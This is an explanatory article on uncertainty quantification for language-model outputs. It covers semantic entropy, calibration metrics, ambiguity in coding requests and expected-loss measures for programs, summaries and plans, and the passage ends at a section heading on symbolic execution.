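# Uncertainty quantification for generated code, summaries and plans

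## How uncertainty is measured for short factual answers

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that measures how much a prediction should be trusted. A forecaster's "70 per cent chance of rain" is a familiar example. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the measure is usually a single number, either an uncertainty score, which rises as an output becomes less trustworthy, or a confidence score, which falls. These scores are useful because language models produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. With a reliable score, a system could withhold a doubtful answer, pass it to a person, consult a reference source or ask the user for clarification.

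Researchers developed most of these methods on short factual questions, which have one right answer that a grader can check quickly. The basic ideas are easiest to see with these questions, because programs, summaries and plans are much less clear-cut. One example is "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, though many people say Sydney.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, or a whole word if the word is very common. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and a decoding procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Can" has probability 0.6 as the first token, and "berra" has probability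 0.98 after "Can", then "Canberra" has probability of about 0.59, ignoring the token that ends the answer.

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has more tokens than "Canberra", though both make the same claim. Many methods therefore use the average log-probability per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) adopt this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success.

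Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding procedure, always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so repeated runs on one question can give different answers. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the first token is "Can" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with 0.3 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become more even, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

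If the model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, it might return "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once.

The ten answers can be used to measure two different things. The first is how spread out they are, which depends on the question and the model and is the same for all ten answers. The second is how much support a particular answer has. Six of the ten name Canberra, and only one names Melbourne. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, call the first uncertainty, written U(x), a function of the question alone. They call the second confidence, written C(x, s), a function of the question and one answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make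 the same distinction and add that only confidence can be compared with a truth, because an answer is either correct or not, while no outside fact determines how spread out a model's answers should be.

Uncertainty, measured by the spread of a model's answers, can be low even when a particular answer deserves little confidence. If nine answers in ten had been "Canberra" and one "Sydney", the spread would be small, but a user who received "Sydney" should place little confidence in it. Liu and colleagues point out that this situation is common in text generation, where the answer a user sees is often itself a random draw. Many papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably.

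### Semantic entropy, step by step

The standard measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. For ten samples the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30. The ten answers above have six distinct wordings, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so their entropy is 1.70. This overstates the uncertainty, because a good part of it comes from the choice between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", which mean the same thing.

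In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed measuring the spread over meanings instead, which they called semantic entropy. In their example, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating the first two as one answer lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues refined the method and made it widely known.

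The procedure begins by sampling answers, usually ten in both papers. Sampling at a higher temperature covers more of the possible meanings but produces worse answers, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at an intermediate value of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, excluding the least likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

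The next step, grouping the answers, is the novel part. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. The algorithm attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because the word "Canberra" alone is not a claim. Suppose the first answer is "Canberra", which starts the first group. "It's Canberra" joins that group because the two answers entail each other. "Sydney" contradicts them, so it starts a second group. The algorithm compares each later answer with only one member of each existing group, so grouping takes little computation compared with generating the answers.

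Requiring entailment in both directions can separate correct answers that differ only in detail. "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" entails "Canberra", but the reverse does not strictly hold, so a strict classifier would put the two in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Such errors seem fairly rare on short answers. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, their classifier agreed with them 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. NLI models perform much worse when the outputs are programs.

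The last two steps are arithmetic. The method adds up the probability in each group and takes the entropy of the totals:

| Group | Sampled answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90, against 1.70 for the raw wordings. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, in which a group's probability is its share of the samples. It requires only the model's text, and in their tests it performed about as well as the full version, which sums the sequence probabilities in each group and rescales the sums to total one. The 2023 paper used a third estimator, the unweighted average of −ln p over the groups, which would give 1.34 for the shares in the table. Semantic entropies from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable,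 even when the groups are identical.

Semantic entropy belongs to a family of methods that measure agreement among several outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists three other families. Token-probability methods score an answer by how probable its tokens were under the model. Self-assessment methods prompt the model to judge or rate its own answer. Internal-state methods check the vectors and attention weights that the model computes while producing its output for signs of error. A developer's options depend partly on access to the model. If a commercial service returns only text, the developer can use only agreement and self-assessment methods, while internal-state methods require running the model oneself.

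### Ranking and calibration

To test any of these scores, researchers collect a large number of outputs, grade each as correct or incorrect, and compare the grades with the scores. Six outputs are enough to show how the main measures work. Suppose a model names six capitals and states its confidence in each:

| Country | Output | Correct? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.98 |
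| Peru | Lima | yes | 0.96 |
| Canada | Ottawa | yes | 0.94 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 0.88 |
| Australia | Sydney | no | 0.86 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | no | 0.84 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 1 if every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gets 0.5. The table contains three correct and three incorrect outputs, which make nine pairs. The correct output has the higher confidence in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. If the model's confidence in Sydney had been 0.95, that output would have ranked above Ottawa, and the AUROC would have been 8/9, or 0.89.

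The ranking is therefore perfect, but the confidence scores are far too high. They average 91 per cent, while the model is right half the time. AUROC does not measure this gap because it depends only on the order of the scores. The scores are poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, about 80 per cent of outputs with a confidence of 0.8 would be correct, and likewise at every other level.

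Two measures detect the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better. Tokyo contributes (1 − 0.98)², or 0.0004, Sydney contributes 0.86², or 0.74, and the average over all six outputs is 0.37. Expected calibration error groups the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages these gaps, weighted by bin size. With bins a tenth wide, the three correct outputs share a bin with a gap of 0.04 and the three incorrect ones share a bin with a gap of 0.86, which gives an error of 0.45. A single bin would give 0.41, so the result depends on the choice of bins.

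By comparison, a model that assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every answer and gets half of them right has an expected calibration error of zero. Its Brier score is 0.25, which is better than the 0.37 in the previous example. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

Whether good ranking is enough or calibration is also needed depends on the use. A system that sends the least certain tenth of its answers to a human reviewer needs only a good ranking, whereas a person who reads "0.86" as the probability of being right needs calibration. Poor calibration is also easier to fix. Given enough graded outputs of the same kind, a developer can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies of correct answers. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change the AUROC, so it cannot fix a bad ranking.

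Semantic entropy is not a probability. A value of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2.30 does not indicate how often the answer is right, so calibration does not apply until someone maps the scale onto frequencies. Kuhn and colleagues had a further reason for preferring AUROC to the Brier score, which would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer. A model supplies a probability for each string of tokens, but nobody can compute that total for free text.

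### How well the scores work

In the original experiments, Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the model got a question wrong, its ten sampled answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average, against 1.89 when it got the question right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and simply counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79. This suggests that, at least on trivia, most of the benefit comes from grouping answers by meaning rather than from the entropy formula.

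Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, with thirty combinations of model and question set. They withheld the supporting passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings, 0.698 for a self-assessment method, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on internal states. This is a clear gain, but an AUROC of 0.79 still means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks more trustworthy roughly one time in five.

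These figures may not apply to current systems. The models in the 2024 paper, such as LLaMA 2, are several generations old. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), which tested twelve methods, found that even with models of that period, the scores filtered out blatant mistakes better than the subtler ones made by strong commercial models.

Semantic entropy's advantage over simpler methods also looks less secure than it did. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much of the possible gain in average quality a system secures by discarding its most uncertain outputs first. On questions with a single correct answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589, while the average entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.593. The second method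 requires only one generated answer, so the nine extra samples used for semantic entropy did not improve the score in this comparison. Developers have little guidance on choosing between such methods, and the survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) says the field lacks comprehensive experiments comparing them in practical deployment.

A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy misses errors the model repeats in every sample. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues target what they call confabulation, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In a 2024 press statement from the University of Oxford, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Other families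 of methods might do better on such errors. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, while its internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is weak evidence, since it is a single example from a model with half a billion parameters.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Textbooks distinguish two reasons why ten answers might disagree. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model lacks knowledge, and more or better training data could reduce it. For example, a model might alternate between Canberra and Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the question leaves the answer open, so it would remain however much the model knew about the world. The question "What is the capital of this country?" produces this kind of uncertainty when asked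 without context.

The classical way to separate them imagines many versions of the model, each with parameters θ that fit the training data. Total uncertainty then splits into two terms:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The first term is the average entropy within each version and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer y and the parameters, or the disagreement between versions, and represents epistemic uncertainty. If one version always answers Canberra and another always answers Sydney, their pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69. Neither version varies its answer, so the first term is zero and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. If both are instead asked to name any Australian city, and each answers Sydney half the time and Melbourne the other half, the pooled entropy is again 0.69. The versions do not disagree in this case,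 so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Hardly anyone can afford many versions of a large language model, and samples from a single version can be used to estimate only the first term. On this reading, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation (2024)* classifies it that way. This label is odd because the method is meant to detect missing knowledge. A model that lacks the relevant fact often spreads its probability over several guesses, which would explain why the method detects errors. The resulting number mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish them.

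Several recent authors doubt that the distinction suits language models. Goloburda and colleagues observe that ambiguity in a question, which is supposed to be irreducible, disappears once the user clarifies the question. The spread of a model's answers is also an unreliable sign of ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations (2026)* gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" and argues that a model's knowledge can make such a question look less or more ambiguous than it is. A model trained on text about only one championship may well give the same name every time.

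Goloburda and colleagues replace the two categories with three: gaps in the model's knowledge, ambiguity in the question, and clear questions that have several valid answers. The third causes the most trouble for the methods described so far. When the team rewrote their questions to accept any one of several answers, semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and all fifteen other methods also did worse. One rewritten question asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If a model answers "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times, its semantic entropy is 0.69, even though every answer is correct.

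## What changes when many outputs are acceptable

When "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" are both correct answers to a question about the English Civil War, an even split between them has the same semantic entropy as an even split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, where half of the answers are wrong. Requests for programs, summaries and plans also often have many acceptable outputs. Whether the methods for factual answers work for these requests depends on why disagreement between samples should indicate error.

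### From disagreement to error

The inference needs four premises:

1. When a model is uncertain, it produces outputs that differ in meaning.
2. Two outputs that differ in meaning cannot both be right.
3. Software can detect whether two outputs mean the same.
4. Each output is simply right or wrong.

For factual questions, these premises imply a minimum error rate. Of the ten answers about Australia's capital, six were Canberra, three were Sydney and one was Melbourne. Only one of the three groups can be right, so at least four of the ten answers are wrong. In general, if the largest group has a share p of the samples, at least 1 − p of the samples are wrong. One can calculate this bound without knowing the correct answer, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

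Agreement is much weaker evidence, since the floor is zero whether ten matching answers are all right or all wrong. Treating agreement as a good sign assumes that a model that answers consistently is usually right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was 0.58, not far above guessing. The paper attributes this to models learning popular misconceptions from people and repeating them confidently.

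### A program, a summary and a plan

The premise that differing outputs cannot both be right largely holds for fully specified programs, as long as "meaning" refers to what the program does. For example, a request might ask for a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, averaging the two middle values when the list has even length. If two programs return different results for the same list, at least one of them is wrong. It is harder to detect when two programs do the same thing. One program may sort the list and pick the middle, while another narrows the list down without sorting it. Their code has little in common, yet they behave identically, and checking that they do is a research problem.

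Sampled programs can all behave the same way and all be wrong. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked to delete "repeating" connections from a graph. The request included an example showing that any connection occurring more than once should be removed completely, including its first occurrence. The model wrote twenty programs that all kept the first occurrence and deleted only the later copies. The semantic entropy was zero because the programs behaved the same way, yet every one failed the example in the request.

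For summaries, the entropy measure fails in the opposite direction. Ten people asked to summarise a long report on a hospital merger might each lead with a different point, such as the cost, the job losses or the effect on waiting times. If none of their summaries entails another, the entailment test puts them in ten groups, and the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. All ten summaries may be good, even though the argument used for factual questions would imply that at least nine are wrong.

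A summary is also rarely just right or wrong, because its accuracy, coverage and readability can vary separately. It can be accurate, for example, and still leave out the main finding. Liu and colleagues say summarisation has no "correct" answer in the usual sense, so they use a function that classifies each output as good enough or not. They note that the choice of function strongly affects an experiment's conclusions.

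Even factual questions have this problem when the answers are longer. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) describe a model that is certain of an answer and can justify it with many different facts, each sufficient on its own. Its samples mention different facts, so few of them entail one another, and the measured uncertainty is about as high as if the model were guessing.

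Plans provide a simpler counterexample to the factual argument. Suppose a driver asks for a route from a depot to a hospital, and the model proposes the coast road five times and the ring road five times. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the factual argument would imply that at least half of the routes fail, but both roads are open and lead to the hospital. The premise that each output is right or wrong is often a fair approximation for plans, unlike summaries, because a plan either reaches its goal or does not, although one successful plan may be more efficient than another.

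The same effect appears on a smaller scale with factual questions. Goloburda and colleagues found that when the model Gemma 3 answered correctly, its uncertainty scores were higher on questions with several valid answers than on ordinary questions. These higher scores also overlapped more with the scores of wrong answers, so a threshold that catches the errors would also reject many correct answers.

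One remedy is to avoid splitting confidence among valid answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) takes the highest confidence the model gives to any valid answer. This is suitable when someone can list the valid answers, such as the factions in a war, but nobody can list every good summary of a report.

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) proposes judging each sample separately instead of comparing samples. A judge, which may be a model, labels each output adequate or inadequate, and the score is the share labelled adequate. With a perfect judge, this method would correctly score the ten good summaries 1, the twenty graph programs 0 and the two sets of routes 1, but such a judge is hard to find.

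### Many ways to act and many ways to read the request

Suppose a user asks for a program to "sort the names". Given the list "anna, Bob, Carl", half of the sampled programs return it unchanged. The other half put capitals before lowercase letters, as many programming languages do by default, and return "Bob, Carl, anna". The samples form two equal groups with an entropy of 0.69, the same as for the two routes. But the driver would accept either route, while a user who wants an alphabetical address book would accept only "anna, Bob, Carl". The system should therefore pick a route for the driver but ask the user which order they want.

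Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, divide the production of a text into three steps, each of which can lead from one input to many outputs. The speaker first interprets the input, which may be ambiguous, complex or faulty. The speaker then decides what to convey, which can vary when the task is open-ended or depends on personal perspective. Finally, the speaker puts the intended meaning into words, which can be done in many ways.

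Semantic entropy removes only the variation in wording. It still includes variation from different readings of the request, as with the two orders of names, and from different choices about what to say, as with the hospital summaries. For a factual question with one right answer, these two sources add little variation unless the question is ambiguous. For open-ended tasks, they can account for most of the variation.

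The older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not separate these cases. Kang and colleagues follow common usage and count both equally valid responses and ambiguous wording as aleatoric, so the routes and the names would get the same label. Baan and colleagues argue that the distinction conflates where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. For instance, human-written summaries vary partly because their writers received vague instructions about length. This variation is in the data, so it is irreducible by the textbook definition, but clearer instructions would reduce it.

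An ambiguous request can also produce outputs that don't vary. Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty scores were lower on underspecified questions than on questions the model got wrong, because models often answer consistently according to one reading. The graph programs fit this pattern. "Repeating" has two reasonable readings, and all twenty programs followed the same one. A detector based on disagreement works on "sort the names" only because the model's samples happened to split between its two readings.

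### Finding ambiguous coding requests

Programs are a convenient place to study ambiguity, because a computer can run two candidates and observe where they differ. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a system on this idea. Its name is also the paper's title, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the request, and simple mutations, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, produce many more.
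2. The model samples several programs, and the system runs them all on the test inputs. If any outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous.
3. The model receives one program from each group of identically behaving programs and writes questions that would decide between them.
4. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

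One test problem was to write a function "to sort a list of elements". ChatGPT on its own wrote a function that sorted the list in descending order, and it failed the tests. With the new system, ChatGPT asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, and then wrote a correct program.

Mu and colleagues evaluated the system with GPT-4 on MBPP-sanitized, a set of 427 short Python exercises. It flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, with three people answering for each exercise. Pass@1, the share of exercises on which a single generated program passes all the tests, rose from 70.96 to 80.80 per cent. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 73.77 per cent.

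Real users would probably see a smaller gain. The people answering the questions could see the unit tests, including the expected outputs, so their answers could have included information about the tests as well as the program's purpose. The results also do not show how many of the 140 requests were ambiguous. A model may make different mistakes each time it attempts a clear but difficult request, and the consistency check cannot distinguish the resulting differences in program behavior from those caused by ambiguity.

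Jia and colleagues tried to remove ambiguity without involving a user. Their system, SpecFix, samples twenty programs, groups them by behaviour and looks for input-output examples in the request. If at least one group satisfies all the examples, the system selects the largest such group. If none does, the model repairs a program until it satisfies them. The model then uses the selected and rejected programs to change the request as little as possible so that it describes only the selected behaviour. The system keeps the new wording only if a fresh set of samples has lower semantic entropy and agrees better with the examples.

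One request was for a program to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Nine in ten of the programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote swapped the case of the consonants only, which contradicted the example in the request, so a majority vote would have picked a wrong program. After SpecFix inserted the word "Additionally" between the two instructions, every sampled program was correct.

SpecFix modified about 24 per cent of the requests across three models and two sets of exercises. Pass@1 rose by a relative 34 per cent on those requests and by 4.3 percentage points over all requests. The rewritten requests also improved other models' results by 9.6 per cent on average, although in a few combinations the other model did worse. This suggests that much of the problem was in the wording of the requests rather than specific to one model.

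Jia and colleagues also ran SpecFix with GPT-4o on one of the sets, using each of its two goals alone and then both together. Lowering semantic entropy alone improved Pass@1 by 0.9 per cent, improving agreement with the examples alone improved it by 4.2 per cent, and doing both improved it by 6.8 per cent. Reducing disagreement between samples therefore helped, but less than matching the examples, which record what the user wanted.

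Jia and colleagues also tested a version of ClarifyGPT in which a model answers the clarifying questions using the examples in the request, without access to the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, Pass@1 rose from 82.02 to 82.34 per cent on one set and fell from 78.23 to 77.60 per cent on the other. In the vowel example, the system asked five questions, four of them irrelevant. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person may know things the examples don't contain, but it supports the suspicion that access to the tests explains part of the original gain.

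A simpler approach is to ask the model whether a request is ambiguous. When Jia and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the model modified 83 per cent of the requests in one set, and the resulting programs were slightly worse than before. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models both clear requests and deliberately ambiguous versions of them. The models called most requests ambiguous, but only about half of the requests they flagged were. They also had difficulty identifying the ambiguous passage or resolving it.

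These studies used short exercises, and the older ones used models now several generations behind. Newer tests measure how well models ask clarifying questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ambiguous request and an instruction to either write code or ask one clarifying question.

### Measuring how much of the spread is ambiguity

Mu and colleagues treat any disagreement as ambiguity. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, estimate what share of the disagreement comes from ambiguity. A language model first writes several clarifications of a request, each of which settles on one reading. The main model then answers every clarified version, and the method compares the answers. With x for the request, y for the output and c for a clarification, the total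 uncertainty splits into two terms:

H[y | x] = I[y; c | x] + E[H[y | x, c]]

The formula has the same form as the classical split described earlier, with versions of the request in place of versions of the model. The term I[y; c | x] measures how much the answers change between clarifications, and Hou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity. The other term is the average entropy that remains once the request is clear. For "sort the names", the clarifications would be "respect letter case" and "ignore letter case". If the model writes consistent programs under each, the remaining entropy is zero and ambiguity accounts for all of the 0.69.

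Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset with human labels for ambiguity. It detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. On instructions the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, the figures were 0.813 and 0.660. When they supplied the correct clarifications, the method's AUROC rose to 0.898 on the questions and 0.967 on the instructions, so most of the remaining error came from the model failing to generate the right clarifications. They did not test the method on code.

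*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous makes uncertainty scores better predictors of mistakes, but its models need training data labelled for ambiguity.

The decomposition does not account for a choice between acceptable outputs, such as the two routes. "Find a way from the depot to the hospital" needs no clarification, so the ambiguity term is zero and the full 0.69 falls into the remainder. Hou and colleagues treat this remainder as an estimate of the model's lack of knowledge because they assume that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for questions with one answer, but for the driver's request it makes a harmless choice between two good roads look like a lack of knowledge.

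### Uncertainty as expected loss

Being unsure which route to take is harmless when the driver loses nothing by taking one instead of the other. Wang and Holmes define uncertainty in terms of this kind of loss, using Bayesian decision theory, which evaluates a choice by its expected consequences.

The starting point is a utility function S(y′, y), which states how good the response y′ would be if y were the true or ideal response. The corresponding loss, r(y′, y), is high when the utility is low. If S runs from 0 to 1, the loss can be 1 − S. The uncertainty of a request x is then the expected loss of the best available response:

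R(x) = min over y′ of E[r(y′, y)], with y drawn from the model's distribution p(y | x)

The method samples outputs to stand in for the unknown ideal response. It computes each candidate's average loss against these samples, chooses the candidate with the lowest average, and uses that average as the uncertainty score. Choosing outputs this way is an established technique called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

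For the ten answers about Australia's capital, let S be 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. The expected losses of "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are then 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. "Canberra" is the best response, so the uncertainty is 0.4, which equals the lower bound on the error rate that follows from the four premises. The factual argument is the special case in which only an answer with the same meaning has any value. A system that shows the user a random sample instead of the best one has a higher expected loss, 0.54. Wang and Holmes recommend matching the measure to the way the system picks its output.

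For the two routes, the same utility would give an expected loss of 0.5, since each route matches only half of the samples. But a driver cares about arriving, so it is better to set S to 1 whenever both routes lead to the hospital. The loss is then zero for every pair, and so is the uncertainty. The ten summaries also have zero uncertainty if a reader who hoped for one of them would be fully satisfied with any other.

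Combining this measure with the decomposition by Hou and colleagues separates three situations that semantic entropy cannot tell apart. The table assumes five samples on each side and clarifications that cover the possible readings:

| Samples | Semantic entropy | Part due to ambiguity | Expected loss | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra or Sydney | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 | Look it up |
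| Names sorted with or without regard to case | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 | Ask the user |
| Coast road or ring road | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | Pick either |

To decide when more information is worth seeking, Wang and Holmes compare the model's current expected loss with its expected loss after receiving that information, and call the difference epistemic uncertainty. They note that the information could be a user's answer to a clarifying question. Asking whether letter case matters would lower the expected loss for the names from 0.5 to 0, whereas no question could lower the expected loss for the routes, which is already 0.

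They tested this idea on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, with example translations as the extra information. The system gave the model 128 examples for the sentences with the highest epistemic uncertainty and 4 for the rest. With two GPT models, this produced better translations than giving 128 examples to the same number of random sentences. Selecting by total uncertainty did not always beat random selection, because some of that uncertainty came from differences in phrasing that more examples could not remove.

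With this definition, calibration also doesn't require labelling outputs right or wrong. If the expected loss for a group of requests is 0.2, the actual loss, measured against reference outputs, should also average 0.2. An average of 0.5 would mean that the model is overconfident. On five sets of factual questions, with another language model rating how well answers matched, the expected loss was generally better calibrated than the confidence the model stated when asked, except on TruthfulQA. Wang and Holmes ran no experiments on programs, summaries or plans.

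### Does the choice of utility only move the problem?

A sceptic can reply that the formula leaves the hard question, which differences between outputs matter, to whoever writes the utility function. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), which uses such functions, acknowledges that a utility comparing two outputs is often hard to define. According to *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), the usual choice is a metric of sentence similarity. Such a metric would give the coast road and the ring road a low similarity score, which would bring back the false alarm.

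The objection is strongest for plans. Setting S to 1 when both routes reach the hospital requires a way to tell whether a route reaches the hospital, which is what the uncertainty score was supposed to help with. Comparing a response with hypothetical ideal responses can also penalize a good response for failures in other samples. If one sample in ten uses a closed bridge, the coast road has an expected loss of 0.1 because the failed route is treated as ideal, even though the coast road is as safe as before. A utility that checks only the chosen route avoids this, but then the score depends entirely on that check and not on the other samples.

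The objection has less force for summaries and ambiguous requests. Semantic entropy also involves a value judgement, that outputs agree only if they entail each other, and it applies that judgement to every task. An explicit utility can differ between a news digest and a medical record, and users can dispute it. Calibration then tests whether the predicted losses match the actual ones, but it can't show that the utility measures the wrong thing. Moving the problem to the choice of utility is worthwhile when people can say what they want from an output more easily than which outputs mean the same thing.

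Changing the utility doesn't help when the samples all agree and are wrong. Twenty identical programs have an expected loss of zero under any utility that gives a perfect match the maximum score. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) traces this kind of failure to the assumption that the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one, which few researchers have examined. It proposes averaging over several settings of the model's parameters, which could help if those versions disagree. Wang and Holmes also warn that their measure may do worse than simpler ones when a model is badly calibrated. In the graph example, running any of the twenty programs on the example in the request would have exposed the error.

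## When two programs count as the same

To measure disagreement among sampled programs, a method first needs a criterion for when two programs agree. Semantic entropy treats two sentences as equivalent if each entails the other. The counterpart for code is functional equivalence, which means that two programs behave identically on every valid input, even if their implementations differ.

Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs count as valid. If the request specifies a non-empty list, two median functions can be equivalent even though one crashes on an empty list and the other returns nothing. Two programs can also both be acceptable without being equivalent. For example, if the task is to find any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, they may return different pairs.

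### No general test exists

No algorithm can decide functional equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P and write two others, one that runs P and then returns 0, and one that returns 0 straight away. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) cites the more general result, Rice's theorem, which extends this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

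Many pairs of programs are still easy to compare, especially when they differ, because a single input that gives different outputs proves the difference. Proving that two programs are equivalent requires an argument that covers every input, and there are usually infinitely many. A practical method therefore has to stop checking at some point and assume that each unresolved pair is either equivalent or different. Merging different programs hides disagreement and makes the uncertainty score too low, while splitting equivalent ones makes it too high.

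### Similar code, different behaviour

Comparing the text of two programs avoids having to run or analyse them, but it doesn't establish whether they behave the same way. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two short functions, FindMax and FindMin, which return the largest and smallest values in a list. They have the same loop and structure, and the difference that matters is one comparison sign, > in one and < in the other. A measure of word overlap rates them as nearly identical. CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors, or embeddings, so that similar programs lie close together, also put versions of both functions in the same tight cluster.

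The NLI models that group short answers do no better at grouping programs. When Bouchard and colleagues used one on eleven programs per problem, it put all eleven in a single group for more than 80 per cent of the Python and SQL problems, so the entropy for those problems was zero.

Researchers have tried three substitutes: searching for an input on which two programs behave differently, asking a language model whether they are equivalent, and running them on a sample of inputs.

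### Searching for a difference with symbolic execution

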